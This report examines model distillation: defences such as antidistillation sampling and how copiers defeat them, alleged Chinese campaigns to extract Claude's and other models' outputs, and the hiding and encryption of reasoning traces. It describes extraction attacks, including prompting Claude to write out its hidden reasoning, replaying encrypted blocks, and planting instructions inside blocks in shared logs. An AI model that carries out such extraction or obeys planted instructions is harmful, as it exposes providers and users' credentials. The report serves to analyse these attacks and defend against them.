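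Removing reasoning can therefore prevent nearly all of the gain for a weak student, even when the answers are right. Jiang's student, by contrast, could already solve 68.4% of the problems. Training on bare answers may have taught it to stop working through problems, as happened to the students that Chen and colleagues trained on GPT-5.6 Luna's short answers. It is unknown how much of the fall this explains.

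Jiang lists other limits of the study. The teacher and student belong to the same model family, which may make distillation easier. The model that rated the conversations was the original version of the student, so it may have rated answers in its own style more highly. The copier sent each prompt once and trained on the responses without checking them. Someone who ran the programs or verified the mathematical answers could have discarded much of the poisoned data.

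### Copiers who clean the text or ask again

Savani et al. and Li et al. both assumed a copier that does not adapt to the text it receives. Libon et al. repeated the antidistillation experiment on GSM8K with the original models and 5,231 questions, but let the copier adapt. They focused on settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy, since few customers would accept less.

Antidistillation sampling often makes the teacher repeat nonsense in a loop, so the researchers' first change was to delete repeated characters, lines and phrases with a simple script before training the student. At its stronger settings, the defence had lowered the student's score below what it was without distillation. With the repetitions deleted, the student scored above that baseline at every setting the researchers considered.

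Next, the copier asked again when an answer was wrong. With twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost all of its lost accuracy at the three mildest settings, but stronger settings required more queries. An honest customer who needs a correct answer also has to ask again, and more often when the defence is stronger. Libon and colleagues estimated how many queries such a customer would send. When the copier could send the same number, the student recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy at the stronger settings too.

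Some APIs also let a customer write the beginning of the model's response. Starting every response with the word "First" raised the student's accuracy by about five more points. The defence can change the teacher's top choice most easily where several tokens have similar probabilities, and an ordinary opening word makes this less common by making the following tokens more predictable. DeepSeek lets customers write the opening, while Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

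*The Distillation Game* tested a copier who sends no extra queries and deletes nothing, but gives some traces more weight in training. The weight of a trace y is

w(y) = exp(κ v(y)) / Σ exp(κ v(y′)), with v(y) = −g · ∇log p(y; θ)

θ is now the copier's own student, g is the gradient of that student's loss on a few held-out problems, κ sets how selective the copier is, and the sum runs over the traces in the current training batch. To find helpful traces, the copier reverses the sign of the dot product that the provider uses in antidistillation sampling to find harmful tokens.

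The study also proposed a cheaper defence called product of experts, which mixes the teacher's probabilities with those of a stand-in student:

P(x) ∝ t(x)^(1−γ) · p(x)^γ

The text comes entirely from the teacher at γ = 0 and entirely from the stand-in at γ = 1. Between these values, the mixture lowers the probability of tokens that the teacher considers much more likely than the stand-in does, on the assumption that a student would learn the most from them. The method requires running the stand-in once per token and uses no gradients. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in per cent.

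| Defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, chosen weights | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

Against a copier who chose the weights, antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's and the student's scores by about five points each. Product of experts did slightly better with less computation. A Claude model that scored how easy the reasoning was to check also gave product of experts more high marks than antidistillation sampling. On MATH, choosing the weights raised the student's score from 9% to 13% under both defences, compared with 15% with no defence.

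Discarding bad traces helped much less than weighting them. When the copier discarded every trace with characters from an unexpected writing system or a long run of one token, the student trained on the rest gained only 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling. Libon and colleagues' script kept the sound part of each damaged solution, which may be one reason it helped more.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compared antidistillation sampling with a defence that deletes ten key sentences from each trace. The copier queried the model several times per problem and kept one correct response. It kept the shortest under antidistillation sampling, because that defence produces long, repetitive responses, and the longest under sentence deletion. Under antidistillation sampling, this raised the share of correct training traces from 37% to 72%, but the student's MATH score rose only from 7.9% to 10.5%.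 The copier's best scores were 11.0% against antidistillation sampling and 11.9% against sentence deletion. Repeated queries evidently helped less here than in Libon and colleagues' tests, which used easier problems and milder settings.

These later studies focused on antidistillation sampling, and none reports an attack on DOGe. DOGe's strong results therefore still depend on the assumption that the copier asks once and trains on everything.

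### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A company that wants the best possible model would keep training it after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) added reinforcement learning, the stage that usually follows, in which a model attempts problems many times and training makes its correct attempts more likely. Distillation increases the number of problems that a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then helps it solve those problems more reliably. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 19.8% on three mathematics tests after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% after both.

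The researchers then used antidistillation sampling at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three made the student, a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, worse immediately after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings scored almost the same as one trained on undefended text. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, but it also made the teacher useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues thought even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a company to accept.

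Their test could show little about lasting protection, because even undefended distillation gave the small Qwen model almost no advantage after reinforcement learning. The model averaged 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone and 41.6% when it was distilled first. The Llama model gained about six points from distilling first, so it would have been a better test of whether a defence can remove that advantage. Larger models and tasks other than mathematics remain untested.

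## Distillation campaigns against American models, 2024 to 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of collecting millions of answers, compared with the few thousand that the copiers in these experiments trained on. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers allegedly used proxy services, also called transfer stations. These services open accounts in bulk under false names and pass on other people's requests.

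### Anthropic's accusations

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* described a letter in which Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, of extracting Claude's capabilities. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures. All the counts in the table are minimums.

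| Disclosed | Company | Exchanges | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | 150,000 | Not given |
| February | Moonshot | 3.4 million | Not given |
| February | MiniMax | 13 million | Not given |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| September | Moonshot | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| September | DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
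| September | Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| September | Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their counts can't be added. An exchange also isn't the same as a training example. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

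The companies mainly wanted reasoning, coding and tool use, which means carrying out long tasks with other software. Claude's full reasoning is hidden, so several companies tried to make the model write it out again. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, and this made Claude write its reasoning before answering. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, much as Hong and colleagues did with GPT-5.2-chat. Anthropic's account gives no sign that any of the companies needed to know Claude's architecture.

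Zhipu also wanted hacking skills. Anthropic's top public model, Claude Fable, has extra safeguards against providing them. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up on Fable and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because Zhipu's employees judged those models' safeguards weaker. Refusing a whole category of requests protected Fable, but Zhipu could still turn to other models.

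### Evidence for the attributions

Anthropic says it identified the companies in February from IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. Such evidence could be strong, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

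Some of the evidence also has more than one explanation. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company distilling the model would do this, but so would a reseller's ordinary customers, and Anthropic later accused MiniMax of secretly running a proxy service. The case against SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, seems easier to establish because SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs.

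Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. It also supports restricting chip exports to China and has argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for doing so. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, presents the February and June counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu's name outside China) had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The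 advisory lists the models and skills that each company allegedly copied, but includes little about how the agencies linked the activity to the companies.

Some of these details can't be right. The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The earliest of the listed Claude models, Claude 3.7, came out that February. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, all after the stated period. DeepSeek updated both V3 and R1 during 2025, so the agencies may have meant later versions, but the period would still be wrong.

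The models listed for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have used it without a fraudulent account. The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi-K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Moonshot released Kimi-K3 on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. That may be enough time for a late round of fine-tuning, but in its own account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic names only its Opus models.

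### Similarities between Claude, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2

Outsiders can look for signs of copying in Kimi-K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 because both are open-weight models. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) recovered hidden reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a flaw that the providers have since fixed. An appendix uses the recovered text to test open-weight models.

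The researchers gave Kimi-K3 the first 1% of Opus's reasoning about an exam question (five to nine tokens in their published examples), and Kimi-K3 wrote the rest of the reasoning and the answer. They then measured how many short word sequences Kimi-K3's answer shared with the first 100 tokens of Opus's answer, keeping the closest match from batches of up to 100 attempts. For comparison, they repeated the test with Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, and then had Kimi-K3 and Inkling supply openings for each other. The table gives the average overlap with the answer of the model that supplied the opening, for 15 science and mathematics questions and 15 others.

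| Model tested | Source of opening | Science, without / with opening | Other, without / with opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160 / 0.305 | 0.203 / 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205 / 0.217 | 0.239 / 0.241 |
| Kimi-K3 | Inkling | 0.337 / 0.359 | 0.263 / 0.272 |
| Inkling | Kimi-K3 | 0.411 / 0.414 | 0.306 / 0.320 |

Only the two increases in the first row were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Kimi-K3 answered more like Opus on 29 of the 30 questions when it was given Opus's opening words. But without them, Kimi-K3 resembled Opus less than Inkling did.

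A second test compared the style of the models' reasoning on 90 mathematics and programming problems, using four-word openings. The researchers trained a classifier to tell each model's reasoning from Opus's, and scored it from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Starting with Opus's first four words lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.94 for GLM-5.2 and from 0.99 to 0.97 for Kimi-K3, so both were still easy to distinguish from Opus. Four words from Kimi-K2.5, an older Moonshot model, lowered Kimi-K3's score to 0.96, so Opus's words weren't needed to produce the effect.

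The models picked up some of Opus's phrasing. Kimi-K3's 40 most characteristic phrases normally included none of Opus's top 40, but after Opus's opening they included 12. For GLM-5.2, the overlap rose from none to 15. The shared phrases were mostly variations on "let me think about" and "hmm let me reconsider".

Panfilov and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised Opus's text. If a model gives a passage probability p, the chance of producing it at least once in n attempts is

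1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Kimi-K3 would need about ten billion attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's reasoning, so it had not memorised the reasoning in any practical sense. It would need only about 100,000 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's visible answer when given all of Opus's reasoning about the question. Given the same reasoning, Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would need more than 100 trillion attempts.

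The researchers state that none of this can establish that distillation occurred. They had few problems to work with, the reasoning they recovered might contain errors, and they couldn't control how outside companies ran the models. Kimi-K3 could also have learned Claude's style from the public web, where developers post their Claude sessions.

One known case suggests that the style test can miss distillation. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling. Yet the classifier could tell Inkling from Kimi K2.5 almost perfectly, with or without Kimi K2.5's opening words.

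### Replies from China

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. China's Ministry of Commerce responded in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi-K3. It denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and also called distillation widespread in both countries, as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology noted in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

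A day after the agencies' advisory, the ministry said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It accused the United States of a double standard, saying American companies also distil Chinese models, and objected to user agreements that exclude whole regions. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

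Inkling supports the ministry's point that American companies also use distillation. But Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights for others to use, while Anthropic complained about companies that used fake accounts to get around its restrictions. The ministry did not address those accounts.

### How much the campaigns contributed

The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. That doesn't follow, because the number of queries shows how much the companies wanted Claude's answers but doesn't measure how much those answers improved their models.

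Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, tried to estimate the benefit of distillation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February accusations. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model, since the comparable stage of Olmo 3's training used about 20 billion. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

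Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial. Researchers often find that training on a particular teacher's answers makes a student worse, so using the data well is itself a research problem. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, which uses most of its computation on the student's own attempts, and another model's text can't replace these. He thought Chinese laboratories were good at reinforcement learning, and that they used American APIs partly to make up for a shortage of chips.

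Another model can still grade a student model's attempts. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, a teacher's grades helped a small student more than the teacher's log-probabilities did. Anthropic's February report describes DeepSeek using Claude as a grader, though Lambert thought this was unlikely to have happened during live training, because DeepSeek's access was spread across so many accounts.

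The September figures weaken Lambert's argument about scale. At the number of tokens per exchange he assumed, DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks would total 120 to 300 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. But nobody outside the companies knows how long the exchanges were or how many were used in training. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures.

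These campaigns alone don't easily explain the timing of China's progress. The think tank SCSP estimates from a chart of combined benchmark results that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by that November. If the agencies' starting date of late 2024 is right, most of the narrowing came before or just as the campaigns began. Earlier copying could have contributed, and SCSP warns that benchmark results don't show how much of the progress came from distillation and how much from Chinese companies' own engineering.

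### Detecting, altering and sharing

The agencies recommended that American AI companies detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for example by looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommended subtly changing responses to suspected copiers to make the text less useful as training data. Finally, they recommended that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers share information, because copiers spread their requests across all of them.

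A provider can alter responses only for suspected copiers, as Caliber does with scores, but this depends on accurate detection. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 4,500 copiers and 9,950 honest customers. More than two-thirds of the accounts receiving altered answers would belong to honest customers, who might never notice because the changes are subtle.

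Even a correctly flagged account may serve honest users. Anthropic describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Some proxies use stolen credentials, so altered answers could reach the company the credentials were stolen from. Altered answers could also reach customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek who don't know they are using Claude.

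Copiers may also notice countermeasures. The agencies report that the campaigns used quality checks to detect them. In tests by Libon and colleagues, copiers who cleaned the altered text or asked again recovered much of what they had lost.

### Conversations bought from third parties

A developer can copy a model without querying it, by training on records of other people's conversations with it. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges. Many proxy operators also save the conversations they relay, often without telling their users. Vicuna's developers used other people's ChatGPT conversations in 2023, but the users had posted those publicly.

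Defences aimed at accounts work poorly against this trade, which Martindale (2026) called "an elusive vector" in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Anthropic's detectors look for one narrow task repeated thousands of times, but these requests come from programmers and office workers with ordinary problems. The buyer has no account to ban. If the provider later closes the reseller's accounts, the saved conversations remain for sale, and several buyers can train on the same ones.

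Buyers of customers' conversations with Claude can't choose the questions, ask again after a wrong answer or have Claude grade their student model's attempts. But the conversations cover the work that people pay for, which a copier might otherwise struggle to imagine. To make the conversations less useful for training, a provider has to change what it returns to every customer, for example by showing only a summary of the model's reasoning.

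## Hidden reasoning at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI began hiding its models' reasoning in September 2024, when it released o1-preview. The o1 models were its first to write a long reasoning trace before answering. Customers saw only the answer and a summary of the trace, though OpenAI printed a few full traces as examples in its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*.

OpenAI said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. It hoped to read traces for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. That works only if the model writes freely, so OpenAI did not want to train it to make its reasoning polite or keep it within company policy. Without that training, though, the reasoning might contain things the company would not want to show the public. OpenAI admitted that hiding the traces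 had disadvantages, and said it tried to partly make up for them by teaching the model to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answer.

The monitoring argument explains why a company would not show raw reasoning to every user, but not why it would withhold it from developers who accept unpolished text. Competitive advantage explains that restriction, and results published a few months later showed how much a competitor could gain from the reasoning.

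### What traces are worth to a copier

In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues collected about 59,000 questions and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. They got a reasoning trace and an answer to each question from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model that still showed its reasoning. They then fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 26 minutes, using 16 GPUs.

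Training on the selected thousand examples raised the Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 8 of 30 problems to 15. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 16, and training on a random thousand gave 11. The model trained on the selected thousand solved 17 when the researchers also stopped it from ending its reasoning early. Thirty problems make a small test, but the model also improved on graduate-level science questions, from 49.0% to 59.6%. The researchers suspected that Qwen had already learned to reason in pre-training and that the traces mainly activated the ability.

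DeepSeek used far more data. In January 2025 it released R1, whose reasoning anyone could read, along with six smaller Qwen and Llama models trained on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. About 600,000 of the examples involved reasoning. For comparison, DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own attempts instead, using more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentages of problems solved.

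| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Graduate science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, trained on R1's examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

For a model of this size, imitating R1 worked much better than learning by trial and error. It also took less computation, since the student needed only ordinary fine-tuning.

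Neither project trained a student on the same questions with the reasoning left out, so the gains came from traces and answers together. Jiang tried to isolate the effect of the reasoning in *DistillGuard*, but the method probably deleted many correct answers as well. A provider would learn more from comparing full reasoning with the summary it would return instead.

### Full reasoning compared with summaries

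Anthropic made that comparison in October 2026. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised reasoning solved 71.8%. The difference is 43 problems, which is more than luck in the choice of problems would normally produce, although two training runs can also differ by chance.

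The gap is good evidence that summaries deny a copier something useful. How much they deny depends on b, the student's score before training. The share of the possible gain that summarising prevents is

(80.4 − 71.8) / (80.4 − b)

The two final scores don't establish how much of the gain summarising prevented, because that depends on where the student started. If it started at 70%, summarising prevented 83% of the gain. If it started at 40%, summarising prevented only 21%, and a copier with only the summaries would still have gained almost 32 points. The scores also don't measure what a student would learn from Claude's visible answers and actions alone.

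OpenAI reported a similar result for programming and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). Students trained on exact traces did better than students trained on high-level summaries, and they were still ahead after a small amount of reinforcement learning. Their continued lead matters because Javaheri and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning could undo the harm done by altered traces.

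But reasoning summaries can also be used to train a student. Kopiczko and colleagues, whose students learned from GPT-5.6 Luna's visible actions, also tried adding the summaries that OpenAI's API returns. They again left the reasoning part of each training example empty and put the summary after it. A second training term, calculated on text the student had written earlier, kept its behaviour close to the original. After training on both actions and summaries, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student completed 48% of the AppWorld tasks, up from 7% before training, and solved 28% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 3%.

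A test with an open-weight teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, measured the effects of actions and reasoning summaries separately. Training on the teacher's actions alone raised the same student's AppWorld score from 7% to 18%, and adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%. The summaries accounted for more than half of the gain. A provider could withhold them as well, but its customers would then see none of the reasoning they pay for.

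### Why customers store text they can't read

Google and Anthropic showed full reasoning for a time. Google replaced it with summaries in May 2025, and Anthropic did the same that month with its Claude 4 models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now also send customers the full reasoning in encrypted form.

They do this because a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task. Suppose a developer's program uses a model to fix a bug. The model reasons about possible causes and calls for a test. The program runs the test and sends the result in a new request, along with the conversation so far. Without its earlier reasoning, the model would have a record of the test it called for but not of the causes it had already ruled out.

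The provider encrypts the reasoning and returns it to the customer as a block of unreadable characters. The customer's program stores the block and sends it back with the next request, and the provider decrypts it and gives the text to the model. The provider therefore has to keep only the key on its own servers, instead of the reasoning for every conversation that a customer might resume.

Panfilov and colleagues describe these blocks as authenticated encryption, which hides text and also detects tampering. In simplified form, the provider computes

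block = Encrypt(k, r, a)

where k is the secret key, r is the reasoning and a is associated data, which isn't secret but has to match exactly when the provider decrypts the block. The choice of a determines where a block will work. If it contains only a format version, the block is valid in any conversation. If it also contains the account's number and a fingerprint of the earlier messages, the block is valid only for that account and at that point in the conversation.

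As of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its encryption, but the researchers' tests suggested that each used one key for all its customers' blocks. Such a loose arrangement was practical because it let customers shorten a conversation, resume it elsewhere or switch to a cheaper model without losing the reasoning.

### Private data in published blocks

In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues showed that encrypted reasoning was recoverable at all three providers because the APIs accepted encrypted blocks outside the context that produced them. On most of 120 programming problems, the length of the recovered text closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the API reported. This suggests that they recovered nearly all of the reasoning, though matching lengths can't confirm every word.

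The weakness also exposed customers' private data. Developers often publish logs of their sessions with coding models, including the encrypted blocks. In 315,320 blocks from public repositories, the researchers found 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, which give programs access to paid services. This is about one item per 570 blocks. Of these items, 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses came from real users' sessions.

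Some of the personal information had come from the model's memory, not from anything the user had typed. A developer who removed names and passwords from a log before publishing it would have missed any inside the block, because the block looks like random characters. Developers also could not check a block that came from someone else. Panfilov and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant instructions inside one, where a person reusing the log would not see them.

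### How Anthropic tied reasoning to its conversation

Anthropic's main response, which it calls preserved thinking, began with Claude Fable 5.1. When a customer returns a block, the API checks that the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced it. If anything has changed, the API rejects the request, unless the developer has chosen to have it remove the block instead. *Preserved thinking*, an Anthropic support article, describes editing earlier turns as a common technique in distillation campaigns.

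Anthropic also restricted which models and accounts can use a block. Older models can't read reasoning from Fable 5.1, so a copier can't take it to a model with weaker safeguards. On some models, Claude can read a block only for the account that created it or a linked account. The table combines the check on earlier messages with the restriction on accounts.

| Claude model | Accounts that must leave earlier messages unchanged | Reasoning limited to the creating account |
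|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Created since 31 August 2026 | No |

The account restriction addresses the privacy finding, because a stranger who copies a block from a public log can no longer have Claude read it. The restriction also makes it harder for copiers to move their collected blocks to new accounts after a ban.

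Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation there. On four of the six models, older accounts remain exempt from the check on earlier messages. The exemption is convenient for established customers but makes older accounts more valuable to a copier, and some proxy services in the recent campaigns used stolen credentials.

Anthropic's second layer is a two-stage classifier that screens for attempts to extract the reasoning. It blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. The third layer penalizes repeated attempts. Anthropic lowers usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged for certain requests that its safeguards block.

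Charging for blocked requests matters because a copier can make many attempts. Suppose a request costs one cent and one extraction attempt in a hundred gets past the classifier. Each success then costs the copier one cent if blocked requests are free, and about a dollar if they are charged like any other request. Honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake, but at the stated error rate that would add at most about 0.1% to the average bill. The added cost could be much higher for a developer whose ordinary work resembles an extraction attempt.

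Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting. According to 许, the company said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, whose requests amounted to trillions of tokens.

### The claimed fall of 90 to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. This figure refers to reasoning tokens, whose number is now "10 to 100 times lower than it was before", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). The claim therefore doesn't cover Claude's visible answers, which Kopiczko and colleagues' method could still use.

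The figure is Anthropic's own estimate and covers only distillers the company has identified, so copiers who escaped detection would be missing from the counts both before and after the new protections. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that, according to Anthropic, nobody has yet made a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the protections together. The company also doesn't know how long the reduction will last.

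Even a fall of 99% might leave a large copier with plenty of data. Anthropic attributed at least 151 million exchanges to Alibaba in its September report. If each had yielded one trace, 1% of them would still be about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used for its smaller models. Many of those exchanges probably yielded no hidden reasoning, so the real number would be lower. But Muennighoff and colleagues needed only a thousand good traces for a clear improvement, so the defences might not hinder even a smaller copier who still obtains a few thousand.

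The reduction should matter more to a developer trying to match a leading model across many kinds of work, because that takes much more varied data. It also raises the price of every trace. No one knows whether it has slowed any particular company, and measuring that would require comparing the company's later models with what it could have built otherwise.

### Programs that edit their own history

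Many legitimate programs change a conversation after the model has reasoned about it. Anthropic's developer guide, also called *Preserved thinking*, lists the common cases. If a program rebuilds its standing instructions with the current date for every request, a conversation that continues past midnight fails the check. Other programs delete old search results to save space, add or remove tools, or insert a reminder and remove it a turn later.

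The most common problem is probably compaction, in which a program replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to keep it within the amount of text a model can read at once. If the program keeps recent turns along with their reasoning, the API detects that the messages before them have changed. Anthropic can now do the compaction itself, and has added a way to change tools without editing earlier turns. Both features are in beta.

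A developer can avoid the errors by letting the API drop the affected blocks. Claude then continues without that reasoning and may have to redo it, which can significantly increase the number of tokens the customer pays for. When a program moves a conversation from Fable 5.1 to a cheaper, older model for one turn, the older model also works without Fable's reasoning, but Fable can read that reasoning again when the conversation returns to it.

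Developers with older accounts may not notice the problem, because their own tests run normally on Fable 5.1. A customer who runs the same program from a new account gets errors. Anthropic provides a setting that reports the mismatches without changing how requests behave, so developers can find them before their customers do.

The change lowers costs and shortens waiting times for customers, because the API can reuse its work on earlier text when text is only added to a conversation, not changed or removed. People who use Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, don't have to do anything.

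### Changes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI made a similar change after it found a campaign that had been trying to extract its models' reasoning since early July. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September, says the operators manipulated the models into reproducing their reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or reaching stored conversations.

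OpenAI's API now ties protected reasoning to the messages that came before it, as O’Shei explains. If someone edits an earlier message, the API drops the later reasoning and continues, whereas Anthropic's returns an error by default. OpenAI's choice causes fewer failures, but a developer may not realise that the model has lost that reasoning. OpenAI also scans the text that a model sends to outside tools, since reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

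In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates, a copier would need about 1,850 attempts to collect a thousand traces from the older model and 500,000 from the newer one. Making 500,000 attempts would give OpenAI many chances to notice the copying.

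OpenAI's tests measured how often attacks chosen by its own testers succeeded, while Anthropic estimated how much reasoning real distillers obtained, so the two percentages can't show which company protects its reasoning better. A low success rate in testing doesn't rule out an attack that the testers didn't think of, and a fall in real extraction may partly reflect distillers moving to another provider.

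Google has also closed the weakness that Panfilov and colleagues reported. Its 2025 switch from showing Gemini's full reasoning to showing summaries affected ordinary developers more. Developers who had used the full reasoning to find out why a prompt failed complained on Google's forum that they had lost a debugging tool.

### Checking a model's reasoning from outside

Anthropic later drew similar complaints. In June 2026, a developer looked for the model's reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code had saved on his computer. He found a 600-character signature and no text, as he recounts in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (patrick, 2026). Claude Code displays a summary of the reasoning on screen, and the full version requires an enterprise agreement. He warned others not to promise anyone an audit trail. A company can record what its agent read,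 wrote and did, but not the reasoning behind a particular action.

O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them to supervise a model working on its own. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions may reveal this in its reasoning several steps before it deletes something, when a person could still stop it. Summaries may give the same warning, so how much a customer loses depends on how often summaries omit the warning. The customer can't check this without the original reasoning.

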